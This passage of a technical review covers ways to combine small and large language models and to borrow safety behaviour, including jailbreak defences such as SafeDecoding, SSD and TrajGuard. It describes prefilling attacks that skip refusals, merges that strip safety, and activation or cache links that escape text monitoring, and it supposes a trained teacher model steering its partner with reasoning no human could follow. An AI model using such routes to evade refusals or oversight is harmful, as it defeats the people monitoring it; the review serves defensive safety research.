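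In those pairs, both parent models had learned to refuse. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two models with different safety skills. They trained one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse jailbreak attempts and another to classify medical requests by how harmful they were. The classifier refused almost nothing. The last column shows the results after they cut the refusal model's training data from 262,000 examples to 9,000 to match the classifier's.

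| | Harm level classified correctly, % | Jailbreaks refused, % | Harmless requests answered, % | Jailbreaks refused, matched data, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | 28.7 |
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| Simple average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
| DARE followed by TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 29.2 |

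With the full data, every merge kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to judge how harmful a request was. The two weight differences were almost perfectly orthogonal, so they didn't oppose each other overall. But the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large, and TIES resolves conflicts in favour of the larger change, so it kept the refusal model's change in 73.5% of them. With matched data, the refusal changes were smaller and the merges kept far fewer refusals. After DARE and TIES, the merged model refused barely more often than the original.

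Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the size of the changes largely decides which skill survives. The matched experiment supports that, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of size, because less training also made the refusal model weaker on its own. Size also doesn't explain why classification still failed with matched data, where the best merge reached only 20.0%. Grading harm on a four-level scale may be easier to disrupt than a tendency to refuse. The refusals that survived were also fairly crude, since most of the full-data merges refused about a fifth to a quarter of harmless requests.

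These studies are more consistent than their headline numbers suggest. When both parent models refuse, both sets of weight changes contain refusal, so averaging keeps it. When only one refuses, the outcome depends on how large its changes are and how the merge resolves conflicts. Blending with a base model is the extreme case, because the base has no safety training and the blend only scales down the post-trained model's changes. Even so, in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, halving the refusal model's changes still left 81% of jailbreaks refused, whereas scaling down Gemma 3 12B's post-training changes by a tenth lost most of its gain on ToxiGen. Part of the reason must be that refusing a jailbreak and avoiding toxicity are different behaviours, so a merge that passes one test can still fail the other.

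Testing the parent models isn't enough either. Li, Zhang and colleagues also showed that a manipulated model can look safe on its own and still make the merged model unsafe.

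## CALM, Allspark and two frozen models on one answer

Two models can also answer a question together without being merged, while the weights of both stay frozen. As in proxy-tuning, both usually have to run each time, but there is no subtraction step. The large model either uses information from the small model's activations or takes the small model's text as input.

### CALM

*LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, or Composition to Augment Language Models. A large general model and a small specialist process the same text, and a few trained layers between them let the large model use the specialist's activations at every token.

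These layers use attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens inside a language model. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with a key for every token so far. It then takes a weighted average of those tokens' values, with the most weight on the tokens whose keys match best. In CALM the queries come from the large model, and the keys and values come from the specialist, an arrangement known as cross-attention. Let H_B be the large model's activations at one layer and H_A the specialist's at a corresponding layer. A trained linear map f converts H_A to the large model's width, and then

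Q = H_B W_Q, K = f(H_A) W_K, V = f(H_A) W_V

H_B ← H_B + softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V W_O

Here d is the length of a query. Training adjusts only f and the four W matrices. Bansal and colleagues connected every fourth layer of the specialist in this way. Unlike a steering vector, the vector that CALM adds changes with each token.

Their cleanest experiment used invented facts. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to memorise 25,000 short strings, each standing for a number. A larger PaLM 2 could do arithmetic but had never seen the strings. The models then had to solve sums written in strings, such as three strings standing for 10 + 22 − 24. The small model got 0.7% of these right and the large one none. Combined with CALM, they got 84.3%, although the connecting layers were trained on examples covering only 20% of the strings. The large model couldn't have known what the strings stood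 for, so this is transfer, not elicitation. The connecting layers probably learned some arithmetic too, because the large model alone solved only 73.7% of the same kind of sums in plain numbers.

Bansal and colleagues then tried two real specialists, one trained on text in many languages that have little written material and one trained on code. The last column shows scores for a large model trained directly on the specialist's data. The translation and code explanation scores measure overlap with a reference text, and the other rows show the percentage correct.

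| | Specialist | Large model | CALM | Large model, trained directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into English, ten languages | 37.2 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| Word problems, ten low-resource languages | 5.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| HumanEval: completing code | 19.5 | 16.4 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| MBPP: writing code from a description | 28.0 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| Explaining Python code | 28.0 | 30.4 | 30.5 | 18.9 |

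CALM beat the large model on 175 of the 192 languages in the translation test. Training its connecting layers took only about 5% of the language data and 7% of the code data. Training the large model directly worked better for translation and much better on MBPP, but it badly damaged the model's ability to explain code. CALM avoids that kind of forgetting because it doesn't change the original weights.

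When Bansal and colleagues replaced the code specialist with a small model whose weights were random, the combined model still scored 20.1% on HumanEval, compared with 16.4% for the large model alone. More than half of the improvement on that test therefore came from training new layers on code rather than from the specialist. The specialist mattered more for MBPP and translation. With random weights, the MBPP score fell below the large model's own, and translation improved in only 43 languages.

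### Other links between activations

Later methods link the models at other points. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the key-value cache, the keys and values a model stores as it reads a prompt. A small trained network converts one model's cache and adds it to the other's before the answer begins, so the first model doesn't have to run while the second one writes. On average, sharing caches scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher, depending on the first model, than having the first model write a short analysis for the second to read. It was also faster.

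That comparison favours the caches because Fu and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 examples but ran the text version from prompts alone. They also tried the method with the same model in both roles. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 37.0% on four tests by itself, 46.4% when linked to its own copy and 48.0% when linked to a different model, so about 86% of the gain required no knowledge from a second model. They also warn that a much weaker partner can make a strong model worse, which is a problem for passing skills from weaker models to stronger ones. *Think Before You Speak* (2026), however, mixes the caches of two Qwen3 models without any training and finds that the combination can beat both, even when the smaller model's cache goes to the larger one. The two caches must have the same dimensions. *NinaXander* (2026) describes a more drastic design that connects the first layers of one model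 to the remaining layers of another.

CALM and Cache-to-Cache pass information in one direction only. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, link two models in both directions at every token:

h_receiver ← (1 − σ) h_receiver + σ f(h_sender)

Here f is a trained map and σ is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the receiving model's own activations. At σ = 0 the receiver's activation is unchanged, and at σ = 1 the translated signal replaces it completely. Flamant and colleagues joined two copies of a small model and gave one copy a tool, either a calculator or a program that solves logic puzzles. Unlike Fu and colleagues, they also trained the text version, with about as many trainable weights.

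| % correct | One model alone, no tool | Linked by activations | Linked by text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 37.7 | 95.7 | 98.4 |
| GSM8K word problems | 50.0 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | 37.5 | 64.7 | 29.3 and 31.6 (two runs) |

Text worked slightly better than the link through activations when the message was a single sum, but much worse on the puzzles, where one model had to describe a long set of clues and then copy out a whole table of answers. On ordinary word problems, the link noticeably hurt performance, probably because it disturbed reasoning the model could already do. Flamant and colleagues leave open whether such a link can carry a skill stored in weights rather than supplied by a tool. CALM's experiment with invented strings suggests that it can, at least for facts.

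### How Allspark trains a partner

All of these links require access to both models' internals, and most need training for each pair. Allspark, which Liang and colleagues published in September 2026, needs neither because the models communicate in plain text. The large model starts to reason about a problem and stops after a set number of tokens. The small model, called the teacher, continues from there. They alternate until the reasoning ends, each reading everything written so far, and the large model then writes the final answer.

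An ordinary small model is a poor partner for a stronger one, so the teacher has to be trained for the role. To avoid the cost of training it beside the large model, Liang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the small model as a stand-in. The teacher and the copy alternate on training questions, the copy writes the final answer y, and an automatic check gives a reward R of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning adjusts the teacher to maximise the average reward, and it updates the teacher only on reasoning that the teacher wrote. The value of adding a stretch of text z to the reasoning so far, h, is

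Q(h, z) = E[R(x, y) | h, z]

which is the probability that the final answer to question x will be right if the teacher writes z at that point. The teacher can therefore earn reward for a useful hint without being able to finish the problem.

In the smaller of their two experiments, each question got 32 attempts, and the credit for an attempt was

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the 32. If 8 attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token the teacher wrote in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones, so it takes many attempts to separate good contributions from bad.

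After training, the large model takes the frozen copy's place. ThinkLogit's preference training and CPT also prepared a small model to work with a larger one, but both used the larger model's outputs. On-policy distillation trains the large model itself. Allspark trains its teacher without the large model, so the same teacher can work with several large models.

Asked for the area of an octagon drawn inside a square, Qwen3-4B alone answered 526.5. It was then paired with a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. Before Qwen3-4B had settled the lengths, the teacher suggested treating the octagon as a square with its corners cut off. In its next turn, Qwen3-4B subtracted four triangles and got the correct answer, 567. The teacher can also introduce mistakes. Qwen3-4B alone solved a task about spelling out numbers, but when the two worked together, the teacher wrote a list of the words for tens with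 an extra blank entry at the front. Qwen3-4B's program then looked up the wrong position and turned 99 into "eighty-nine".

### Allspark's results

The experiments with Qwen3-4B show most clearly what the training does:

| Partner for Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, % correct | Logical reasoning, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained 1.7B model | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.7B model after ordinary reinforcement learning | 89.8 | 79.6 |
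| 1.7B model trained with Allspark | 96.1 | 82.8 |

An untrained teacher made the larger model worse on both tests. The small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning became much better at mathematics on its own, but it was the most harmful partner, lowering Qwen3-4B's score to 89.8%, the same as the small model's own. The Allspark teacher removed this harm but added very little. On the 128 questions in each test, the pair got one fewer right in mathematics and two more in reasoning than Qwen3-4B alone. Liang and colleagues also used the same questions to choose which saved version of the teacher to test.

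The larger experiment used two open-weight models from Thinking Machines Lab. The teacher was Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. Its partner was Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The problems came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one grid into another. Liang and colleagues took the 1,000 public training puzzles, trained the teacher on 904 of them and kept 96 for testing, with three attempts at each.

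At its best of four effort settings, Inkling solved 78.1% alone and 81.6% with the teacher. The difference is 10 of 288 attempts, on only 96 puzzles, so chance could account for it. A test halfway through the teacher's training is more informative because it includes an untrained teacher. In one attempt at each puzzle, Inkling scored 75.0% alone, 66.7% with the untrained teacher (eight fewer puzzles) and 76.0% with the trained one (one more puzzle than alone).

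The gains were larger when Liang and colleagues gave the same teacher to models from other developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 improved by 11.5 points. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra improved by 17.7 points at its moderate thinking setting and by 5.2 points at its full setting. The teacher had never been used with either model, and both divide text into tokens differently.

However, the baselines were at a disadvantage. When Kimi or Nemotron worked alone, it got no credit if it was still reasoning when it reached a fixed token limit. With Allspark, the program closed the reasoning at the limit and asked for an answer separately, so a model that ran out of tokens could still answer correctly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the forced answer. Measuring the teacher's own contribution would require running the large model once alone with the same forced ending and once with an untrained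 teacher, a control that Liang and colleagues applied to Qwen3-4B and Inkling. The transfer between families is promising, but the 11.5 and 17.7 points are best read as gains from the whole procedure.

Allspark also costs more to run than a single model. Kimi and the teacher together kept 7.7% fewer tokens than Kimi alone, but the estimated cost per attempt was 21% higher because each model has to read everything the other writes. For Inkling, the cost was 1.4 to 1.8 times as high at the same effort setting.

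### Lending out finished reasoning

The small model can also finish all of its reasoning first and then pass it to another model at once. *PreciseCoder* tested this by giving the reasoning of the 9-billion-parameter code-repair model to five stronger models and to the small model's own untrained base. Edit precision is the share of changed lines that the repair needed.

| Receiving model | Edit precision alone, % | With the 9B's reasoning, % | Repairs passing tests alone, % | With the 9B's reasoning, % |
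| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0 | 62.1 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 55.3 | 60.9 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.8 | 63.3 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5 | 66.1 | 86.1 | 87.3 |

The 9B model's own repairs passed the tests only 64.6% of the time, but its edit precision was 67.9%. So the stronger models improved mainly in edit precision, the one thing the small model did better. The first three received the text as the beginning of their own reasoning. The interfaces for Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol don't allow that, so those two read it as part of an ordinary message. Qwen3.8-Max still had the largest gain in precision, so ordinary access to a closed model is enough.

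As with Allspark, reasoning from an untrained small model did harm, lowering the pass rate of Qwen3.6-27B's repairs by 7.4 points. A 9B model trained only to pass tests edited less precisely than Qwen3.6-27B (41.7% against 51.0%), yet its reasoning raised the larger model's precision by 7.4 points. Reasoning from a 9B model trained to edit precisely raised it by about 10. The test-trained model couldn't pass on a habit of precise editing that it didn't have, so the likelier explanation is that both trained models were good at finding the fault. The test-trained model quoted every faulty line in 78% of its reasoning texts, compared with 43% for the untrained one. If so, much of what the larger model received was help with the particular bug, along with some advice about restraint.

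### Instructions written from a small model's experience

Help with one bug is no use for the next one, so the small model has to run again for each problem. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down general lessons instead. The model attempts a set of training tasks. One AI agent reads a sample of the attempts, looks for the causes of failures and successes, and records them in a set of notes. A second agent uses the notes to propose a change to a file of instructions, called a skill. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks, but it keeps the notes either way, so that later proposals don't repeat a failed idea. The finished instructions go into the prompt of whichever model will use them, and the model that produced them no longer has to run.

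Tang and colleagues gave instructions written from the experience of Qwen3.5-4B to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| % correct | No instructions | From the 4B model | From Gemini's own experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveMath: multiple-choice mathematics | 33.0 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| SealQA: web search | 29.4 | 40.0 | 44.7 |
| SpreadSheet: editing spreadsheets | 50.5 | 18.1 | 76.6 |
| OfficeQA: questions on long documents | 48.6 | 48.5 | 60.7 |
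| ALFWorld: simulated household tasks | 85.9 | 87.3 | – |

The gain on LiveMath is too large to be chance, even with only 124 test questions. Gemini also gained more from the instructions than the small model, whose score rose from 29.1% to 49.7%. Google's Gemma 4 31B did better still, scoring 73.1% with these instructions and 56.7% with instructions from its own experience. The small model had only 35 training problems to learn from, and LiveMath instructions averaged 85 lines across the models tested, which leaves little room for new mathematics. The instructions must mostly have brought out reasoning that the larger models were already capable of, or taught them how to choose between the options in this kind of test. Either way, the result shows that a model's normal score can be far below what it can do.

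Tang and colleagues traced the very poor spreadsheet result to two causes. The 4B model's instructions included workarounds for its own weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing the complete scripts it would otherwise have used. The instructions also required so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of permitted steps before finishing. Instructions from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the same score to 63.4%. A contrast pair's difference can also carry a small model's habits into a larger one, but there is no written instruction that someone could find and delete.

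### What text changes for safety

Passing text between the models requires no logits, weights or shared vocabulary, and text is the easiest channel to inspect. A developer can log it, filter it, or have another model check it for harmful content before the stronger model reads it. Removing the text also removes its influence, because the stronger model's weights haven't changed.

Activations and caches are much harder to monitor than text. Fu and colleagues suggest that sharing caches could protect privacy because the models wouldn't have to exchange explicit text, but this would also stop an overseer from reading the exchange. Flamant and colleagues show that activations can carry a lot of information. In one test, a model wrote programs for specific mathematics problems it had never seen in words, using only signals from the other model's activations.

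The large model's safety training is also more likely to keep working when the help comes as text. Logit arithmetic can override a refusal at the token where it would begin, while a model that reads text still computes its own probabilities and can refuse. However, the experiments with Allspark, PreciseCoder and WikiSkill didn't test harmful requests, and a model might be less likely to resist reasoning inserted as if it had written it than the same words in a user's message. Filters on single messages are also limited, because people can sometimes combine ordinary-looking answers into something harmful.

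Readable text is useful only if someone reads it and it fairly reflects what the models are doing. A WikiSkill file is short enough to check once, before anyone uses it. The 9B model in *PreciseCoder* wrote about 4,000 tokens for each small bug. For programs with no bug, it wrote about 16,000 and repeated its most frequent sentence 195 times on average. At that length, other models would have to do most of the reading.

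Allspark's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, apart from a length penalty in the Inkling experiment, so nothing in it encourages honest or clear reasoning. In one test question about the role of a claim in an argument, the teacher overstated what the passage said, and the larger model then chose the right answer. That exchange would have earned full reward during training. With enough training, a teacher might learn phrases that push its partner towards correct answers for reasons no human reader could follow. The gains with Kimi and Nemotron are some evidence that this hasn't happened yet, since a private code between two copies of Inkling-Small would probably mean little to models from other developers.

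## Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Refusing a harmful request takes much less ability than solving a mathematics problem, so safety may be one of the easier skills to borrow from a small model. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used a model with 1.1 billion parameters to protect models up to twelve times its size. Their method, SSD, mixes the two models' next-token probabilities as the large model generates text. Proxy-tuning, an earlier method, had already used similar arithmetic to cut a base model's toxic output to almost nothing. The difficulty is getting the large model to refuse harmful requests as the small one does without making its other answers worse.

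### Shallow and deep safety training

Safety-trained models refuse mainly through the first few tokens of a reply, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". If the reply starts some other way, the model tends to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. This weakness fits the earlier finding that steering a model to write JSON also weakened its refusals. Some interfaces let the user write the beginning of the reply, and an attacker can use this to skip the refusal, which researchers call a prefilling attack.

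Deep safety training teaches a model to stop and refuse even after its reply has begun to comply. Standard training has much less effect on the later tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after training in stages.

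A model that is writing a harmful answer may already have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then read the model's activations at that marker. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly these activations separated harmful replies from harmless ones. The activations at the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. The ability to refuse late in a reply may therefore be partly latent in the model, and a small model would only have to elicit it.

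### SafeDecoding

SSD builds on *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a similar observation about the first token. The paper examines the next-token probabilities of Vicuna 7B, an early chat model with weak safety training, during a successful jailbreak. "Sure" was by far the most likely opening, but "Sorry" and other typical beginnings of a refusal were still among the top candidates. Modestly raising their probability could therefore be enough to make the model refuse.

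To provide that push, they fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the expert, on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. Both models then read the user's request. SafeDecoding takes the top k tokens from each model and keeps those on both lists, using the smallest k that leaves at least five tokens. It scores each remaining token by

p_original + α (p_expert − p_original)

with α = 3, and rescales the scores so that they sum to one. This resembles proxy-tuning with probabilities in place of logits. It guides only the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest alone.

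SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak against Vicuna from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. Generation took 3% to 7% longer per token, and scores on a test of ordinary conversation fell slightly.

But guiding two tokens repairs only the shallow part of safety. Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 replies, the model refused at first and then complied. They call these cases rare, although 31 in 250 is about 12%. Their attack success rates may also leave out such cases, because they counted an attack as a failure whenever the reply contained a standard refusal phrase. However, they also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the replies were, and those ratings fell sharply too.

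SafeDecoding gave almost no protection against prefilled replies in Wang and colleagues' tests. When a reply to a harmful request began with 20 tokens of a harmful answer, Vicuna completed it 68.8% of the time, with or without SafeDecoding.

### Why a much smaller expert causes trouble

SafeDecoding's expert is as large as the model it protects, so someone has to fine-tune a second full-sized model. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues gave deep safety training to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, and used it as the expert to guide Llama 2 13B.

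This simple substitution failed because no single value of α worked well for both arithmetic and safety. At a high α, the combination became much worse at arithmetic word problems, and at a low α, it still completed too many harmful replies.

Rearranging the formula helps show why:

p = (1 − α) p_large + α p_small

The small model supplies 30% of the mixture when α = 0.3 and 80% when α = 0.8. The difference p_small − p_large includes both the small model's gaps in knowledge and its cautious behavior, because SSD, unlike proxy-tuning, has no contrast pair to cancel the gaps.

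Keeping only the tokens on both lists adds to the problem because it can remove the token that is needed. On a math word problem, the correct next number may not be among the small model's top choices. On a harmful request, the word that would begin a refusal may be too far down the large model's list to be kept.

### How SSD switches between two rules

SSD uses one rule when a request seems harmless and another when it seems risky. To tell the two apart, it uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once in about the time it takes to write one. The program keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, replaces that token and discards the rest. Emulated fine-tuning also used speculative decoding to recover some of its lost speed.

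In SSD, the small safety-trained model drafts three tokens at a time, and the program checks them against the mixture of both models. After every seven tokens of output, it computes the match ratio:

β = (drafted tokens that passed the check) / 7

On an ordinary question, both models produce helpful answers, so the large model accepts many of the small model's draft tokens. When a jailbreak works on the large model but not on the small one, the small model drafts a refusal while the large model complies, so few draft tokens are accepted. Wang and colleagues found that the difference in acceptance rates between harmless and harmful requests was largest near the start of a reply.

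Every reply begins under the Intersection rule, which favours usefulness. It keeps tokens that both models rank highly and gives the small model a low weight, 0.3 for the Llama models. If none of the large model's very top choices survives, SSD uses the large model's own list instead. When the match ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, SSD changes to the Union rule. This allows the top ten tokens from either model and raises the small model's weight to 0.8. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison with the threshold backwards, but its text and diagram agree on this version.)

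This invented example shows one token under each rule. For brevity, its lists are smaller than SSD's. Intersection needs at least two shared tokens, and Union takes the top two from each model. The harmless request is a sum whose answer is 13. For the harmful request, the reply has already begun to comply.

| Request | Next token | Large model | Small model | Intersection, α = 0.3 | Union, α = 0.8 |
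| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | "13" | 0.70 | 0.25 | **0.57** | 0.34 |
| Harmless | "14" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Harmless | "12" | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | **0.46** |
| Harmful | "First" | 0.80 | 0.04 | **0.57** | 0.19 |
| Harmful | "Then" | 0.15 | 0.02 | not allowed | 0.05 |
| Harmful | "I" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Harmful | "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.70 | not allowed | **0.56** |

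Suppose six of the first seven drafted tokens pass on the harmless request. The match ratio is 0.86, so SSD stays with Intersection and picks "13". Under Union, it would have picked the small model's wrong answer, "12".

On the harmful request, Intersection excludes "Sorry", and the reply continues with "First". If only two of the seven drafts then pass, the match ratio is 0.29 and SSD switches to Union. The next token is "Sorry" if the models' probabilities are still roughly the same. By then the reply contains seven more tokens written under the wrong rule, so the method needs a small model that can refuse after a bad start.

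SSD lowers the threshold by 0.1 each time the rule stays the same, because the two models agree more as a reply gets longer. This keeps ordinary answers from accidentally triggering a rule change, but it also makes SSD less likely to react to a reply that turns harmful late.

### What the small guide achieved

Wang and colleagues tested 330 harmful requests, beginning each reply with the start of a harmful answer. Another language model judged whether the completed reply was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful completions when that start was 20 tokens long. "Direct training" means they gave the large model itself deep safety training.

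| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Direct training | SSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 30.6 | – | 5.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | – | 1.5 | 5.9 |

For Llama 2 13B, SSD reduced the number of harmful completions from 107 to 18. The protection weakened as the bad start grew longer, with the rate of harmful completions rising from 3.3% after 10 tokens to 8.2% after 40. Llama 3.1 needed a different guide, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, because SSD requires both models to have the same vocabulary.

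SSD caused few extra refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics. For Llama 2 7B, the refusal rate rose from 20.0% to 20.8%, compared with 28.4% under SafeDecoding and 29.6% after direct training. A stricter count based on refusal phrases showed a larger increase, from 26.8% to 30.4%.

SSD also made the models faster than they were with plain decoding. Llama 2 13B took 29% less time per token, and the two 7B models took about 10% less. But a company that already uses ordinary speculative decoding might lose speed, since SSD discards drafts whenever the models disagree.

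The main cost was in mathematics. The next table gives scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems from earlier sections.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Direct training | SSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | – | 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | – | 10.3 | 75.2 |

Llama 2 13B lost nearly a fifth of its score, even though Intersection limits the small model's influence. I wouldn't put much weight on SSD's large apparent advantage over direct training. Llama 3.1's fall from 81.8 to 10.3 suggests that its direct training went badly wrong, not that deep safety normally does this much damage to a model's arithmetic.

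Wang and colleagues also don't report how the small model does on harmful requests by itself. The small model supplies most of the mixture under Union, so SSD may work partly by handing risky requests over to it. A simpler system that passed those requests to the small model entirely might do as well. Relying on the small model would be fine for a refusal, but worse for a harmless question that happened to trigger the switch to Union, since the small model would then write most of the answer.

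These large models are all old and small by the standards of late 2026. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the hardware to test anything above 13 billion parameters. A larger model's output would probably match a tiny guide's less often on difficult but harmless questions, which would make the match ratio a less reliable sign of risk.

### When both models agree

The match ratio measures agreement, not safety. If a jailbreak works on both models, they agree, and SSD has no reason to change rules.

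The ablation tests hint at this problem. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the smaller, safer model under Intersection from 0.4 to 0.6, harmful completions of prefilled replies rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. They suggest that the mixture became more like the small model, so more drafts passed and SSD switched to Union less often.

SSD also did worse than SafeDecoding against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna. Three of them succeeded 18%, 10% and 8% of the time with SSD, compared with 4%, 0% and 0% with SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in conversational style between TinyLlama and Vicuna. Another possibility is that some of the jailbreaks also worked on TinyLlama.

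Jailbreaks that work on large models often work on small ones too, and Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, use this as a defence. A tiny model first writes 20 draft answers to each request. A separate guard model then reads the request and the drafts. If it marks more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe, the request never reaches the large model. The tiny models had only 125 or 135 million parameters, but the quality of their drafts hardly matters because nobody sees them.

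SSD assumes nearly the opposite. It needs a small model that refuses when the large one complies, while Cai and colleagues need one that complies too. Both can work because SSD's small model has had extra safety training and the draft models Cai and colleagues use haven't.

The safeguard reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with the same guard reading only the request. It classified harmless requests correctly 98% of the time, the same as the guard alone. It could classify jailbreaks against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about a second, while a guard that waited for the full answer took more than a minute and a half in one test.

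The reduction varied widely by attack. It was 57% for GCG, an automated attack whose prompts carried over well to small models, but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, whose prompts mostly didn't. The safeguard therefore helps least against attacks specific to the large model, which are the ones SSD should handle best.

### Reading the large model's own activations

Other defences from 2026 look for signs of harm inside the large model instead of borrowing safety skills from another model. This makes sense if, as *Any-Depth Alignment* found, those signs grow clearer as a harmful reply continues.

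Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, mapped where the activations for harmless and malicious instructions usually lie. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's activations often looked harmless, but they drifted towards the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. TrajGuard tracks

risk = distance from the harmless region − distance from the malicious region

averaged over eight layers and recent tokens. If the risk stays high for three tokens in a row, the program pauses and asks the model to judge the text so far. Over 12 kinds of jailbreak, average success fell from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral 7B. Monitoring added 5.2 milliseconds per token. The second check matters a great deal, because false alarms on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points without it and by 1.0 with it.

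*TERM*, by Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also intervenes while the model writes. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens and compares this with the spread while the model was reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, TERM shrinks or reverses what one layer adds to the activations. It does this without a map of harmful regions or a safety vector like those in the section on activations. TERM stopped 97.0% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, up from 38.1%, and kept 94.3% of the model's normal speed. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%.

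The method helps some models less than others. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the defence rate only from 66.7% to 68.4%. It is also unclear why disturbing one layer so often produces a refusal. The effect depends heavily on the option to reverse the layer's contribution. When Dang and colleagues removed that option, the defence rate on Llama fell to 41.7%.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of monitoring with speculative decoding. A small model drafts a whole step of the answer. The large model scores the step's quality, and a small classifier scores the step's safety from the large model's activations. If the step seems unsafe, the program deletes it, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the small model write several alternatives, and keeps the safest one.

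The reasoning is that a jailbreak makes safe continuations unlikely but not impossible. If each alternative has a probability p of being safe, then the chance that at least one of K alternatives is safe is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.2 and K = 5, this is 67%. On Qwen3-32B with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model, SafeSpec reduced attack success by 15% and still ran 2.06 times as fast as normal on harmless requests. SafeSpec judges safety from the large model's activations, so the small model contributes speed and alternatives but no safety skill.

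### Whether ordinary drafting changes safety

Many companies already use speculative decoding just for speed. If a draft model's caution can improve a large model's replies, a badly behaved draft model might also make them worse.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer harmful answers. The training cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 93% to 2% when it ran on its own. Kadadekar then used it to draft for an unchanged 3-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the normal draft model.

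This result is expected, because ordinary speculative decoding keeps a drafted token only if the large model would have chosen it anyway. A bad draft wastes time but doesn't change the answer. The test therefore mainly rules out software faults. It doesn't cover random sampling or newer methods that draft several branches at once, and a run with a 70-billion-parameter model was not compared with the same model running without drafting.

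SSD's safety comes from checking drafts against a mixture that includes the small model's own probabilities. This lets the small model influence the answer, which drafting alone does not. Whoever runs SSD therefore has to trust the small model, which isn't necessary with ordinary speculative decoding.

### Attackers who know the defence

Almost all of these results come from attacks designed before the defence existed. An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for its weaknesses, so success against old attacks is weak evidence of lasting protection.

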